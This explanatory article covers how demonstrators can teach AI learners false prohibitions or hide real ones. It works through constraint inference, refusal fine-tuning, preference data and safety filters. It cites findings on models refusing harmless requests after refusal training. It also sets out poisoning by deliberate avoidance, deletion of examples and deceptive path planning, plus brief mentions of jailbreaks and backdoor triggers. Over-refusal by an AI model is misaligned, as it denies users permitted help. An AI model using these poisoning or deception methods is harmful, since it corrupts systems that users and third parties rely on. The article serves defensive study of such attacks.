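# How demonstrators can manipulate what an AI learns is forbidden

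## How does an AI learn from examples what is forbidden?

Many AI systems learn how to behave from recorded examples, called demonstrations. A self-driving car can learn from routes that people have driven, and a chatbot from requests that people have paired with model answers. The person, company or system that supplies a demonstration is the demonstrator, and the AI system in training is the learner. Learners also pick up prohibitions from demonstrations. These are rules that some action, state or kind of answer is not allowed, and the technical literature calls them constraints. Because the rules come from the demonstrations, demonstrators can lead a learner to treat a harmless act as forbidden, or keep it from learning that a dangerous one is.

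Developers rely on examples because many prohibitions are hard to write down. *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a car merging onto a highway. A small gap to the next car that is safe in slow, dense traffic and good weather is unsafe at high speed in bad weather. Experienced drivers keep a safe gap, though few could state the rule as a formula.

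Good drivers, however, seldom merge dangerously, so recordings of their driving contain hardly any examples of the forbidden act. A company that wanted some would have to ask people to drive dangerously. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) starts from this problem. A learner can still infer the prohibition from what the demonstrations lack. Alternatively, somebody can write examples in which a forbidden request comes up and the model declines.

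A policy is the learner's way of choosing an action in each situation. A reward is a number that scores how well an action serves the task, such as minutes saved on a route. Fine-tuning means training an already trained model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples.

### Learning from what people do

A visitor to a foreign city sees people carry crumpled paper for several blocks until they reach a bin. People don't enjoy carrying litter, so the visitor suspects a rule against dropping it. Tan and Ong (2019), in *Bayesian Inference of Social Norms as Shared Constraints on Behavior*, presented 200 Americans with similar scenes. Participants rated a norm against littering more likely when a walker kept the paper and less likely when the walker dropped it. Their estimate rose again if a bystander then asked the walker to pick it up.

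An AI can learn what is forbidden through constraint inference, which means working it out from what competent demonstrators avoid even though it would have helped them reach their goal. If drivers all avoid a shortcut, for example, a rule probably forbids it, but they would avoid a dead end with or without a rule. Liu and colleagues illustrate the procedure on a grid map. The learner plans the shortest route to the goal and compares it with the expert's route. It marks as forbidden any ground on its own route that the expert went around, then plans again, repeating this until the two routes match.

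Many rules can explain the same detour, from a ban on one tile to a ban on everything the expert never touched. *Learning to maintain safety through expert demonstrations in settings with unknown constraints* (2026) explains that methods in this field therefore look for the smallest set of prohibitions that makes the demonstrations likely. The method of Zhang and colleagues also creates artificial examples to supply some of the missing evidence. Using only safe demonstrations, it models how the machine moves, generates nearby manoeuvres that would have earned more reward, and treats those as probable violations. These methods assume that an expert who passed up a reward did so because of a rule, so a demonstrator who had another reason will mislead the learner.

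An inferred prohibition is also more rigid than an inferred dislike. In an example from Liu and colleagues, a short road earns a reward of 10 and a detour earns 9, yet the experts always take the detour. The learner could infer that the short road carries a penalty, such as 1.5 points, or that it is banned. If the detour later gets slower and its reward drops to 8, a learner that inferred the penalty will take the short road, which it values at 8.5. A learner that inferred the ban will keep taking the detour, however low its reward falls. A developer wants this behavior if the ban is real, but if the learner inferred the ban wrongly, losing reward will not correct the mistake.

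Direct imitation, or behaviour cloning, uses no explicit rule. The learner fits a policy that reproduces the demonstrator's action in each recorded situation. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, gives the example of how firmly to grasp a wet cup, which is easy to show but hard to specify. A robot that has copied many careful grips will not crush the cup, but only because none of the actions it copied involved crushing. The prohibition therefore covers roughly the situations that were demonstrated. In other situations, an imitator may "hallucinate actions", in the words of the survey *Learning from Observation* (2025), and one small departure from the expert's path can lead to a cascade of errors. Developers accept this weakness partly because letting a robot explore by trial and error can itself be costly or unsafe, as the textbook *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (2026) points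 out.

### Learning from refusals, comparisons and labels

Developers can show a language model forbidden requests in training without hurting anyone, so they can teach it directly what to refuse. They fine-tune it on harmful requests paired with refusals. One such request, in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026), asks for the steps to break into a locked filing cabinet and steal documents from an office. Most of the words in that request are harmless, but training links them to refusal too. The researchers removed the harmful part of such requests and tested what remained, such as how to open a filing cabinet and retrieve documents legally. One model declined about 4% of these harmless requests before refusal training and all of them after training on refusals alone. It still declined 71% when ordinary helpful answers carried four fifths of the weight in training.

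This is over-refusal, a model's refusal of harmless requests, and here it arose without any attacker. The choice of harmless examples mattered far more than their number. With about 22,000 general-purpose examples in the training mix, the same model refused 96% of a set of school arithmetic problems. With 248 examples that closely resembled the harmful requests, it refused 1%, though it became somewhat less resistant to harmful requests. A few hundred well-chosen examples can evidently change a great deal about what a model refuses, which would be as useful to a saboteur as it is to a developer.

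In a preference comparison, a rater records which of two answers to the same request is better. Suppose a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix. One answer names them and explains the danger, while the other declines to discuss chemicals. The rater's choice teaches the model whether the topic is forbidden. In the training sequence the US standards institute NIST (2025) sketches, developers first fine-tune a model on ideal answers. They then train a second model to predict the raters' choices and use its predictions as the reward when training the first model further. Newer methods often train the model directly on the pairs of answers.

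The *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes using a total of over 100,000 pairs of this kind for writing, instruction following and safety. For the safety pairs, the developers instructed their own model to refuse and marked that refusal as the better answer, so that the contrast would teach which categories of request to refuse. Comparisons can also narrow a prohibition that refusal training has made too broad. In a Hausa-language experiment, *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026) reports that a model refused 40.5% of harmless requests after fine-tuning on example answers and 11% after preference training, while it still refused every harmful one. The paper's explanation is that a model learns how to refuse from example refusals and when to refuse from comparisons. The experiment covers only one language and one training recipe, but this explanation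 is plausible more generally.

Many deployed chatbots also have a safety filter, a separate classifier that marks users' requests and the model's answers as safe or unsafe. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) calls this kind of moderation "load-bearing" in today's systems. The filter learns from examples of both safe and unsafe text, so its developers don't have to infer what is forbidden from what the examples leave out. They do need many labelled examples. According to *TRACE* (2026), Alibaba trained its Qwen3Guard filters on 1.19 million labelled requests and answers. Some filters also detect whether an answer is a refusal, which *GLiGuard* (2026) treats as a separate task because it lets developers measure over-refusal.

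### What poisoning is

Poisoning means adding, changing or withholding training data to alter what a system learns. This is a little broader than the usual definition, such as NIST's, which mentions inserting or modifying training samples but not withholding them. The poisoning rate is the share of the training data that the attacker controls, so 50 planted routes among 1,000 are a rate of 5%. A low rate can still mean many examples. *SAGE* (2026), a paper on cleaning poisoned data, cites a finding that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of a web-scale image collection by buying expired internet domains. In a collection of 400 million images, that would be 40,000 images.

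To teach an AI that an open bridge is forbidden, an attacker can add example routes that go around it. An attacker can also change the labels on existing examples without altering the examples, for instance by marking a safe request as unsafe or by swapping the better and worse answers in a comparison. The survey *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* (2025) also describes attacks that alter an example but keep its correct label, and attacks that fabricate both the example and the label. *SAGE* notes that correctly labelled poisoned examples are harder to spot because each one agrees with its label.

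In an omission attack, the attacker deletes the routes that crossed the bridge but adds nothing false. The poisoning rate is a poor measure of this attack because it counts planted examples, and there are none. The share of true examples removed is a better measure.

Poisoning happens during training, while other attacks target a finished system in use. Stickers on a stop sign can make a car's vision system misread it, and a specially worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, can get a chatbot to answer what it would normally refuse. The effect stops when the stickers come off or the conversation ends, but a poisoned system stays faulty for all its users until somebody repairs or retrains it. Backdoor attacks combine both methods. The attacker poisons the training data so that the system learns to react to a trigger, such as a rare phrase, and uses the trigger later.

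### The two aims

An attacker can try to make the learner acquire a false prohibition, which is a rule against an action that is in fact allowed. The attacker can also try to cause a missing prohibition, where the learner fails to acquire a real rule.

| | False prohibition | Missing prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Result | The system is useless for something allowed | The system does something it should not |
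| In a car | It never uses an open bridge | It drives onto a closed one |
| In a chatbot | It will not explain how to open one's own filing cabinet | It explains how to break into someone else's |
| Who is harmed | Users, and the operator who loses their custom | Often third parties who never used the system |
| First sign | Complaints, long detours, more refusals of harmless test requests | An accident, a report of misuse, or a safety test that happens to try the forbidden act |

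Both aims are older than today's large language models. According to NIST, researchers in 2008 fed a spam filter fake spam full of words from ordinary mail, and the filter then blocked more legitimate messages. Around 2016, attackers sent millions of emails to try to poison Gmail's filter so that it would let their malicious mail through.

Wrongful refusals are easier to discover than forbidden help, because a person whom a chatbot wrongly refuses has a reason to complain, while a person who gets forbidden help has a reason to keep quiet. According to NIST, poisoning that degrades a system across the board usually shows in the standard performance measures, but poisoning aimed at a few chosen cases is notoriously hard to defend against. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) attributes this difficulty to how little such attacks change overall performance. Even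 a false prohibition could therefore go unnoticed for a long time if it covers only a single bridge or topic.

Even a high rate of over-refusal is weak evidence of an attack, because the rate varies so much among ordinary models. Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026), in *How I Aligned Your Model*, tested eight open models on harmless requests phrased like harmful ones, in 60 languages. Google's Gemma 4 refused 3.2% of them and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B refused 31.8%. Without a trusted earlier version of the model to compare against, an investigator could hardly tell planted refusals from a cautious developer's choices.

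### Who supplies misleading examples

A malicious demonstrator wants the fault itself, like a rival who wants the car to be useless or a criminal who wants the chatbot to comply. A self-interested demonstrator accepts the fault as a means to something else. For example, residents of a quiet street might contribute drives to a navigation company and always go around their own block so that the company's cars do the same, without wishing the company any harm. Motives of this kind already appear in research, where some poisoning techniques have also been proposed as ways to protect people's own data.

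An honest demonstrator can also give examples that are true but unrepresentative. In *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026) simulated two experts crossing a small grid map, one preferring grass and the other rocks. Only the water tiles were forbidden. From ten routes by each expert, the learner correctly marked the water as forbidden, but also marked several ordinary tiles that neither expert had happened to visit. Honest people can similarly disagree about how to label data. When Neuwinger and colleagues asked safety experts to check the team's labels, the experts agreed with 91% of the "harmful" ones but only 65% of the "harmless" ones, often because they still considered a softened request harmful. If such experts had written the labels themselves, a developer might have mistaken some of their caution for sabotage.

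A saboteur who wanted those ordinary tiles closed could have submitted the same twenty routes as the two honest experts. To tell sabotage from honest demonstration, an investigator needs facts from outside the data, such as who chose the routes, what they stood to gain, and which other routes they could have supplied.

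## How can truthful demonstrations teach a false rule or hide a real one?

A demonstration is truthful if the behaviour it records really took place, but it can still mislead a learner. If a driver takes the long way round an open bridge, the learner may conclude that the bridge is closed. If the bridge really is closed but the driver makes only trips for which it would be no use, the learner may never find out about the closure. Both errors are possible because constraint inference compares what demonstrators did with what they would have done if nothing had been forbidden, which the learner has to assume because demonstrations don't record it.

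In *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Scobee and Sastry (2019) turned this comparison into a probability calculation that much later work builds on. The calculation is simple enough to do by hand on a small map, so we can count how many truthful drives it takes to teach a false rule or hide a real one.

### Finding the rule that explains the detours

Suppose three routes lead from a depot to a customer. The bridge takes 20 minutes, the ring road 30 and a farm track 40. Each route's reward is minus its travel time in tens of minutes, so the rewards are −2, −3 and −4. Drivers prefer fast routes but don't always take the fastest one. Scobee and Sastry describe such drivers with a standard model from inverse reinforcement learning, the study of how to infer people's goals from their behaviour. In this model, the probability that a driver takes a route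 is proportional to e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the route's reward.

This gives 0.135 for the bridge, 0.050 for the ring road and 0.018 for the track. Their sum, which the literature writes as Z, is 0.203. Dividing each number by Z gives that route's share of ordinary drives, which is 66.5% for the bridge, 24.5% for the ring road and 9% for the track. A rule C removes the routes that break it, and Z(C) is the sum over the routes that remain. If the rule closes the bridge, Z(C) is 0.068, and the shares rise to 73.1% for the ring road and 26.9% for the track.

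The learner now receives N recorded drives with rewards R₁ to R_N and looks for the rule under which those drives would have been most probable:

P(drives, given C) = e^(R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N) / Z(C)^N, or 0 if any drive breaks C

The numerator is the same under every rule, so the learner can raise the probability only by making Z(C) smaller. To do that, it has to forbid behaviour that was probable, but it can't forbid anything a demonstrator did. The best rule is therefore the one that forbids undemonstrated behaviour with the greatest total probability. If no demonstrator crossed a bridge that most drivers would have used, banning the bridge raises the probability a lot, while banning driving through a ditch barely changes it, because hardly anybody would have done that anyway.

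Scobee and Sastry consider only small rules, each of which bans one place, one action or one feature such as a type of ground, so that the method does not ban everything the demonstrators did not do. Their algorithm adds the best small rule, recalculates the probabilities with that rule in force, and looks for the next one. This greedy search can miss the best combination, but its first two rules remove at least 75% of the probability that the best possible pair would remove, and for longer lists the figure is always at least about 63%.

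After each round, the algorithm uses KL divergence, a standard measure, to calculate how far the predicted mix of routes still differs from the observed mix. The search stops when the next rule would reduce this difference by no more than a set threshold, for which Scobee and Sastry settled on 0.1. In the bridge example, the rule is added because the reduction is the natural logarithm of 0.203/0.068, or 1.09, well above the threshold.

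The reduction depends only on how probable the deleted behaviour was, not on the number of demonstrations. A single drive along the ring road would be enough for the algorithm to ban the bridge. In the next round it would also ban the farm track, for a reduction of 0.31, because the drive did not use the track either.

### How much one drive is worth

Scobee and Sastry treat all candidate rules as equally likely at the start. A more cautious learner could start out thinking a rule unlikely and update with each drive. Under the same model, the chance of seeing a drive on the ring road is 24.5% without a rule and 73.1% with the bridge closed, so each such drive multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed, rather than that there is no rule, by 2.99. A drive on the farm track raises the odds by the same factor, since its chance goes from 9% to 26.9%. The factors match because closing the bridge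 scales up the chances of all remaining routes equally.

If an unconstrained demonstrator would do an act with probability p, all other behaviour has a total probability of 1 − p. Ruling out the act therefore makes each remaining kind of behaviour 1/(1 − p) times as probable. By Bayes' rule, each compliant demonstration multiplies the odds in favour of the rule by the same factor. For the bridge, p is 0.665, so the factor is 2.99.

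A learner starts by giving "bridge forbidden" a 1% chance, or odds of 1 to 99. Five drives that avoid the bridge multiply those odds by 238, which raises the probability to 71%. Ten such drives raise it to 99.8%.

If the bridge is open and the drivers behave as they usually do, five drives in a row will all avoid it only about once in 238 attempts, so the learner is right to treat five such drives as evidence of a prohibition. But a driver who avoids the bridge on purpose can produce the same five drives every time, and each takes only ten minutes longer than the fastest route. Fifty minutes of extra driving is enough to make the learner rate a false prohibition as more likely than not, even though every entry in the data is accurate.

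The formula also shows how to hide a real rule. If the drivers are delivering to customers on the near side of the river, each might have only a 1% chance of crossing the bridge without the rule. Each compliant drive then multiplies the odds of a rule by 1.01, and a hundred multiply them by only 2.73, less than a single drive on the original task. The table gives the number of compliant drives needed to raise the probability of a rule from 1% to above 50%.

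| Chance that an unconstrained driver would have done the act | Factor per compliant drive | Compliant drives needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.01 | 458 |
| 10% | 1.11 | 44 |
| 66.5% (the bridge) | 2.99 | 5 |
| 90% | 10 | 2 |

With a stopping threshold of 0.1, the learner accepts a rule only if the banned behaviour would have made up more than about 9.5% of ordinary behaviour. A demonstrator who keeps this share, p, below that level can supply any number of law-abiding drives without teaching the rule.

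One recorded crossing is much stronger evidence against a prohibition than one compliant drive is for it. Under a hard rule, one that allows no exceptions, the probability of a crossing is zero, so a single recorded crossing rules the prohibition out. Scobee and Sastry acknowledge this limitation and say that their method may then settle for a less restrictive rule. A truthful recording of one driver who ignored a closure could therefore hide the closure from the learner, however many others obeyed it.

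A learner can make a real rule harder to hide by assuming that some people break rules. Suppose it expects 5% of drives to cross even a closed bridge. Each avoidance then multiplies the odds that the bridge is closed by 0.95/0.335, or 2.84, while each crossing divides them by 13.3. One crossing cancels about 2.5 avoidances, so a saboteur would need crossings in more than about 29% of the drives to turn the evidence against a real rule. The assumption does very little to protect against a false rule. Five deliberate avoidances still raise the probability of a closure from 1% to 65%, compared with 71% without the assumption.

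Papadimitriou and Brown (2024), in *Bayesian Constraint Inference from User Demonstrations Based on Margin-Respecting Preference Models*, offer another way to use demonstrations that break rules. Their learner receives ranked groups of demonstrations and infers rules of varying severity from the ranking. A violation then helps the learner infer the rule instead of refuting it, provided the person ranking the groups is honest.

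### What the original tests found

Scobee and Sastry first tried their algorithm on a simulated nine-by-nine grid. Agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right and preferred short paths. The true rules banned certain tiles, a direction of movement and a type of ground. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm recovered rules of all three types. It failed to learn a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, because an agent heading right would almost never make that move even if it were allowed.

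The researchers then varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. A larger share of the inferred rules was false when the threshold was lower or there were fewer demonstrations. With a very low threshold and fewer than ten demonstrations, many of the inferred rules were false even though they closely matched the recorded behaviour. A close fit to the demonstrations is therefore poor evidence that the learner has found the right rules.

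More demonstrations help because an allowed act eventually turns up in one of them. An act just probable enough to pass the threshold of 0.1 will be missing from ten ordinary demonstrations about 37% of the time, and from fifty only 0.7% of the time. But if the demonstrator deliberately avoids the act, it will be missing no matter how many demonstrations there are.

In the second test, sixteen volunteers walked across a room with an obstacle on the floor, which the researchers divided into squares one foot wide. The researchers had first recorded people crossing the empty room to see how they ordinarily walked. The algorithm correctly inferred that something blocked the middle of the room, but it also marked three free squares as forbidden. It missed some of the obstacle's squares because the squares it had already banned made people unlikely to reach them. A lower threshold might have caught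 those squares, at the risk of marking more free ones as forbidden.

The algorithm both inferred false prohibitions and missed real ones, even though nobody was trying to mislead it. The test had only 16 walkers on one floor, so we can't tell from it how common such errors are.

### Choosing tasks that reveal or conceal a rule

An earlier method shows more clearly why the task matters. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) assumes that demonstrators take the most efficient safe route, or close to it. Like the later method of Zhang and colleagues, its method generates more efficient routes that nobody took and treats them as violations. It then searches for a set of forbidden places that would explain both the routes people took and the ones they passed up.

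A five-by-five grid has more than 33 million possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 of these sets fit the routes the demonstrators took. Also considering the shorter routes they did not take cut the number to three. No further demonstration could have distinguished those three, because no trip on that grid has a shortcut that passes through just one of the two cells in doubt.

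The same paper proves that this limit is general. A learner can be certain only about the outer edge of a forbidden region, to a depth of one step of movement, because a shortcut that cuts deeper passes through several forbidden places and the learner cannot tell which of them matters. If the demonstrator is minimizing distance, the learner can infer nothing from a straight path about what lies beside it, since no shorter path exists. A demonstrator who records only trips that run straight past a forbidden area therefore obeys the rule but gives the learner no reason to suspect it.

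Gaps in coverage can also cause false prohibitions. In a test with a simulated car, the algorithm marked a cluster of free cells as unsafe because no demonstration had crossed them, while some of the better-scoring routes it generated had. Those routes also passed through the real obstacle, but the algorithm could infer only that something along each route was forbidden.

Brown and Niekum (2019), in *Machine Teaching for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied how a helpful teacher can choose demonstrations. In machine teaching, the teacher already knows the lesson and looks for the smallest set of examples that will convey it. Their learner infers rewards instead of prohibitions, but the problem is similar. In one example, a grid of six cells contains a grey cell that the demonstrator dislikes. Two trips across the grid both show the demonstrator's behaviour accurately, but they don't teach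 the same amount. A trip from one starting point leaves open the possibility that the demonstrator doesn't mind the grey cell. On a trip from the top-right corner, the demonstrator has to go out of the way to avoid the cell, which shows the dislike.

The SCOT algorithm lists every comparison between actions that the learner has to get right, works out which comparisons each possible demonstration would teach, and repeatedly picks the demonstration that teaches the most new ones. On 20 random grids, it chose an average of 17 single-step demonstrations, all correct, and the learner then picked a wrong action in 0.7% of positions. An older selection method also chose only correct demonstrations but stopped after about 8, and the learner then picked a wrong action in 19% of positions.

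A saboteur could reverse the goal of such an algorithm and submit the correct demonstrations that teach the least. Brown and Niekum mention that research on optimal teaching can help people design attacks on demonstration data and defend against them. The algorithm requires the teacher to know the complete lesson, which an outsider may not. A company that supplies driving data and knows the local road closures would be in a good position to use it.

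### When the learner has the reward wrong

So far we have assumed that the learner has an exact measure of how attractive each route is. It calculates p from a reward that its developers supply, so if the reward is wrong, p is wrong too. Researchers have assumed for years that the reward is known, and *Learning Neural Control Barrier Functions from Expert Demonstrations using Inverse Constraint Learning* (2025) still defines the task as finding the rule that an expert obeys while maximising a known reward.

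Suppose the bridge is open but charges a toll that drivers dislike as much as thirty minutes of travel. The bridge's true reward is −5, but the learner counts only minutes and still uses −2. Ordinary drivers now cross the bridge on 9% of trips. There is a 62% chance that five ordinary drives all avoid it, and if they do, the learner will conclude that the bridge is probably closed. The drivers have behaved normally and the records are accurate. Someone who wanted the learner to avoid the bridge could therefore make it less attractive to drivers, without tampering with the data.

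The learner also needs an accurate estimate of how closely people follow the reward. Scobee and Sastry's model has a setting for this, which is 1 in the bridge example. At 2, drivers stick more firmly to the fastest route, so each avoidance multiplies the odds of the rule by 7.5, and three avoidances make the rule more likely than not. At 0, drivers choose at random, so each avoidance multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and it takes twelve avoidances. A developer who overestimates how efficient drivers are will build a learner that infers rules too readily.

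Chou and colleagues make the extreme assumption that demonstrators are perfectly efficient, so a single detour proves that the shorter route is forbidden. When they collected steering data from people in a driving simulator, they loosened this assumption and treated a lower-cost route as certainly unsafe only if its cost was less than 90% of that of the route taken. On the bridge map, the bridge's cost is only two thirds of the ring road's, so even with this margin, one leisurely drive on the ring road would lead the learner to conclude that the bridge is forbidden. A wider margin would protect against such drives, but they note that the learner may then learn very little.

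Measuring ordinary behaviour beforehand, as Scobee and Sastry did with people in the empty room, is better than guessing it. This works if nothing changes except the rule. It also gives whoever supplies the baseline a second way to influence the result, because p would then depend on their recordings too.

### What later methods changed

The original method works only when each action has a predictable result. McPherson, Stocking and Sastry (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations*, extended it to actions with uncertain results, such as driving a vehicle that may skid. Each compliant demonstration still becomes 1/F times as probable under the rule, where F is the ratio of the two sums and equals 1 − p in the bridge example. They tested this on 100 simulated trips in which every move had a 10% chance of going in the wrong direction. The first five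 rules the algorithm inferred were real. The sixth banned a permitted tile at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, and the algorithm missed real bans outside that area.

The method also learns how much risk a rule permits. It allows no more risk of ending up in a forbidden place than the demonstrators accepted, though it never sets the limit so low that the map becomes impassable. One driver who took a big risk and got away with it can therefore loosen the learned rule for everybody, making it weaker than the real one.

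Real machines also move through continuous space, where a learner can't check every possible ban. In *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Anwar, Malik and colleagues (2021) replaced the list of candidate rules with a neural network that rates each action in each situation as allowed or forbidden. Training repeats the cycle of planning and comparing that Liu and colleagues illustrated on a grid map. Each round adjusts the network to rate the expert's behaviour as more acceptable and the learner's as less acceptable. An extra term in the training objective penalises unnecessary bans.

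In the paper's experiments, agents with different bodies or goals could reuse the learned rules. This is useful when the rules are real, but a false prohibition could also spread to every machine that uses the network.

Other work widened the range of rules a learner can represent. *Positive-Unlabeled Constraint Learning for Inferring Nonlinear Continuous Constraints Functions from Expert Demonstrations* (2024) deals with forbidden regions of complicated shape, and *ILCL* (2025) deals with rules about the order and timing of actions. A wider range helps a learner express the real rule, but it also leaves more false rules that could fit the same demonstrations. In the *ILCL* tests, the researchers gave every method the features that the true rules depended on, a hint that a learner in ordinary use would not have.

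A measure of confidence seems to be the change most relevant to manipulation. *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes a method that lets the developer choose a confidence level, such as 90%. The method then returns a rule that has that probability of being at least as strict as the real one. With few demonstrations, the rule is very strict and the machine performs poorly. The method can relax the rule as demonstrations accumulate, and it reports when the developer needs to collect more.

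This makes the learner lean towards false prohibitions, which is sensible if an accident is worse than a detour. But the method assumes that the experts act optimally under the real rules, so its confidence level covers only the uncertainty from having little data. If someone deliberately avoided the bridge on a thousand drives, the learner would treat all of them as optimal. If the developer responds to a warning by asking the same supplier for more drives, those could make the learner more confident in a false rule.

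### Behaving differently because somebody is watching

All of these methods treat demonstrations as samples of ordinary behaviour, but even honest people's demonstrations often are not. Brown and Niekum cite experiments in which people gave different demonstrations when teaching a task than when simply doing it. A good teacher avoids repetition and chooses informative examples.

Brown and Niekum's learner, BIO-IRL, uses the fact that its demonstrations were chosen to teach. It looks for an explanation under which the demonstrations are both good behaviour and a good choice of lesson. In one example, it infers from a single trip that the demonstrator values two features equally, because a teacher with a clear preference would have shown a different trip. In a simulated ball-sorting task, it learned faster than a standard learner from the same informative demonstrations.

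The same reasoning would make BIO-IRL easier to deceive. If a supplier who knows about a bridge closure shows only trips on the near side of the river, an ordinary learner remains unsure about the bridge, but a learner that trusts its teacher may conclude that the bridge is open, because it expects a teacher who knew of a closure to show it.

Researchers have also studied agents that act to mislead an observer who is inferring their goals, usually for protection, such as stopping thieves from working out where a cash truck is heading. Inverse reinforcement learning depends on how often an agent visits each situation, so the agents in *Deceptive Sequential Decision-Making via Regularized Policy Optimization* (Kim, Benvenuti and colleagues, 2025) plan both to earn reward and to shift those frequencies. They can push the observer towards any wrong conclusion, towards one particular wrong conclusion,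 or towards a tie between the truth and a falsehood.

The team tested this in a simulated computer network in which an attacker watches five machines and tries to identify the one that matters. An attacker using a neural network picked the right machine in all 100 runs without deception and in none with moderate deception. But stronger deception did not always work better, and at one of the highest settings the attacker was right in 42 runs. Across the experiments, the deceptive agents kept at least 98% of the reward they could have earned honestly. They probably lost so little partly because the researchers had set the decoy machines' rewards at 1% of the real machine's, so a decoy gave up almost no reward by behaving strangely.

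These agents conceal goals, and nobody in the experiment was inferring prohibitions, but the result carries over in one important respect. The observer's method depends on how much effort actions appear to take, so an agent that knows the method can find the behaviour that produces the wrong conclusion with the least effort, which on the bridge map is taking the ring road.

An observer that later finds out the truth is harder to fool. In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer* (Cao, Xu and colleagues, 2026), an agent travelled to a secret destination many times. After each trip, the observer learned the full path and the real destination and updated its model. Existing deception methods became much less effective, although a new planner that anticipated the observer's updates continued to work. A learner that infers prohibitions doesn't usually get this correction. After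 a detour, nobody tells it whether the bridge was open, and if it has accepted the false rule, it won't drive there to check.

### How people tell a rule from a preference

People face the same problem when they watch strangers, and they don't treat the strangers' desires as known. In Tan and Ong's experiments on littering and returning cafeteria trays, participants judged both what a person wanted and whether a norm existed. The researchers then compared several models of these judgements. For littering, a model in which both norms and desires influence behaviour had a correlation of 0.93 with participants' answers, compared with 0.77 for a model with desires alone and 0.46 for one with norms alone. The tray results were less decisive, because the model with desires alone did about as well as the full one.

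A norm applies to everyone in the same place, while a desire belongs to one person, so it matters how many different people avoid the bridge. Suppose 5% of drivers dislike bridges and never use them, and the learner initially assigns a 1% probability to the bridge being closed. If one driver avoids it repeatedly, the learner can attribute this to dislike, and the probability will never rise above about 17%. If five different drivers each avoid it once, the probability rises to 60%. A learner that pools all the drives without recording who made them can mistake one persistent driver for many. A saboteur with several accounts could imitate many drivers even if the learner did record this.

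Even a learner that watches several honest agents can pick up many rules that don't exist. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction in Markov Games*, Oldenburg and Tan (2024) placed a learner in a simulated orchard beside three experienced agents that followed five norms, such as not taking apples from another agent's land. The learner considered 68 possible norms and updated its belief in each one as it watched. By the end it had accepted 83% of the real norms, but only 32% of the norms it accepted were real.

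Watching for longer made this worse. A quarter of the way through, 47% of the accepted norms had been real. In Scobee and Sastry's grid test, more demonstrations reduced the share of false rules because allowed behaviour eventually appeared, but in the orchard some of it never did. The agents cleaned the river regularly, so it never became more than 55% polluted, and the learner concluded that moving around during heavy pollution was forbidden. Oldenburg and Tan call such cases "accidentally fulfilled prohibitions".

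The learner added to the problem by updating each norm separately, so one piece of missing behaviour could support several overlapping norms. Scobee and Sastry's algorithm avoids this by recalculating the probabilities after each new rule. Once it has inferred a ban on the bridge, the absence of drives across it no longer supports a further ban on, say, every road over the river.

The orchard learner also missed a real norm that was hard to follow. Farmers were required to pay the agents that cleaned the river, but they had to chase those agents to do so and often failed. As a result, the learner often inferred that the norm did not exist.

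In another run of the simulation, three agents started without any established norms. Each tentatively obeyed norms that it thought might exist, and the others counted this obedience as evidence for those norms. Although no agent tried to plant a rule, the group eventually agreed on a set of norms, many of which served no purpose. The paper attributes this partly to the agents' built-in penalty for breaking a norm they believed in.

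## What can be done by leaving examples out?

A driver who deliberately avoids an open bridge has to take a slower road. Anyone who controls the recordings can get the same result without the slower drives by deleting some of the recordings. Suppose a company records fifteen ordinary drives on the bridge map. About ten will cross the bridge and five will not. If the company deletes the ten and gives the learner the other five unaltered, the learner's estimate of the probability that the bridge is closed rises from 1% to 71%, just as it would if five drivers had deliberately avoided the bridge.

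Deletion can also hide a real rule. The more forgiving learner assumes that 5% of drives will cross even a closed bridge. If two drivers in a hundred ignored the closure, the full set of recordings would leave almost no doubt that the bridge was closed. But if the supplier keeps only those two drives and four of the others, the odds the learner assigns to a closure fall to a little over a third of what they were before it saw any drives.

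### Deleting the nearest examples

Most research on poisoning treats deletion as one method among several, or ignores it. *Broadly Applicable Targeted Data Sample Omission Attacks* (Barash, Farchi and colleagues, 2021) studies attacks that only delete training examples. The attacks are on classifiers, which sort items into categories. The attacker picks one item that the classifier gets right and tries to make the classifier get it wrong without changing the item. The attacker can see the whole training set and may delete at most √n of its n examples, which is 20 out of 400 or 50 out of 2,500.

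The simplest method deletes the training examples that most resemble the item the attacker wants misclassified, except those that have the label the attacker wants. For example, to make a classifier label a particular handwritten 4 as a 9, the attacker removes the 4s that look most like it. Two other methods repeatedly retrain a classifier to find which deletions do the most damage. One removes the example whose removal does the most damage at each step, and the other, a genetic algorithm, combines and varies whole sets of deletions.

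When the attacker knew exactly how the victim's classifier worked, the genetic algorithm succeeded in 80% of attempts against a network that classified film reviews and in all attempts against one that recognized digits. On an artificial set of 400 points, it succeeded in 85% to 99% of attempts against four types of learner but only 58% against a fifth. Overall accuracy barely changed. Barash and colleagues prove that, in a simplified model of learning, deleting examples of one kind can raise the learner's error by at most roughly that kind's share of all items.

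Attackers who did not know the victim's configuration did much worse. Against three networks that sorted photographs into ten categories, they succeeded in 14%, 15% and 25% of attempts. These rates were still higher than the 8.5% average that an established benchmark reports for other poisoning attacks on two of those networks. On the simpler datasets, success rates ranged from 15% to 90%.

A safety filter is a classifier, so the same method might work on one. Deleting the unsafe examples closest to a request could produce a missing prohibition, and deleting the closest safe ones could produce a false prohibition. But Barash and colleagues did not test a safety filter, and each of their attacks changed the label of only one item, whereas a criminal would want a filter to let through many versions of a request. For a filter trained on 1.19 million examples, like Alibaba's, their limit would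 allow about 1,090 deletions, and nobody has shown whether that would be enough.

### Hiding parts of signed records

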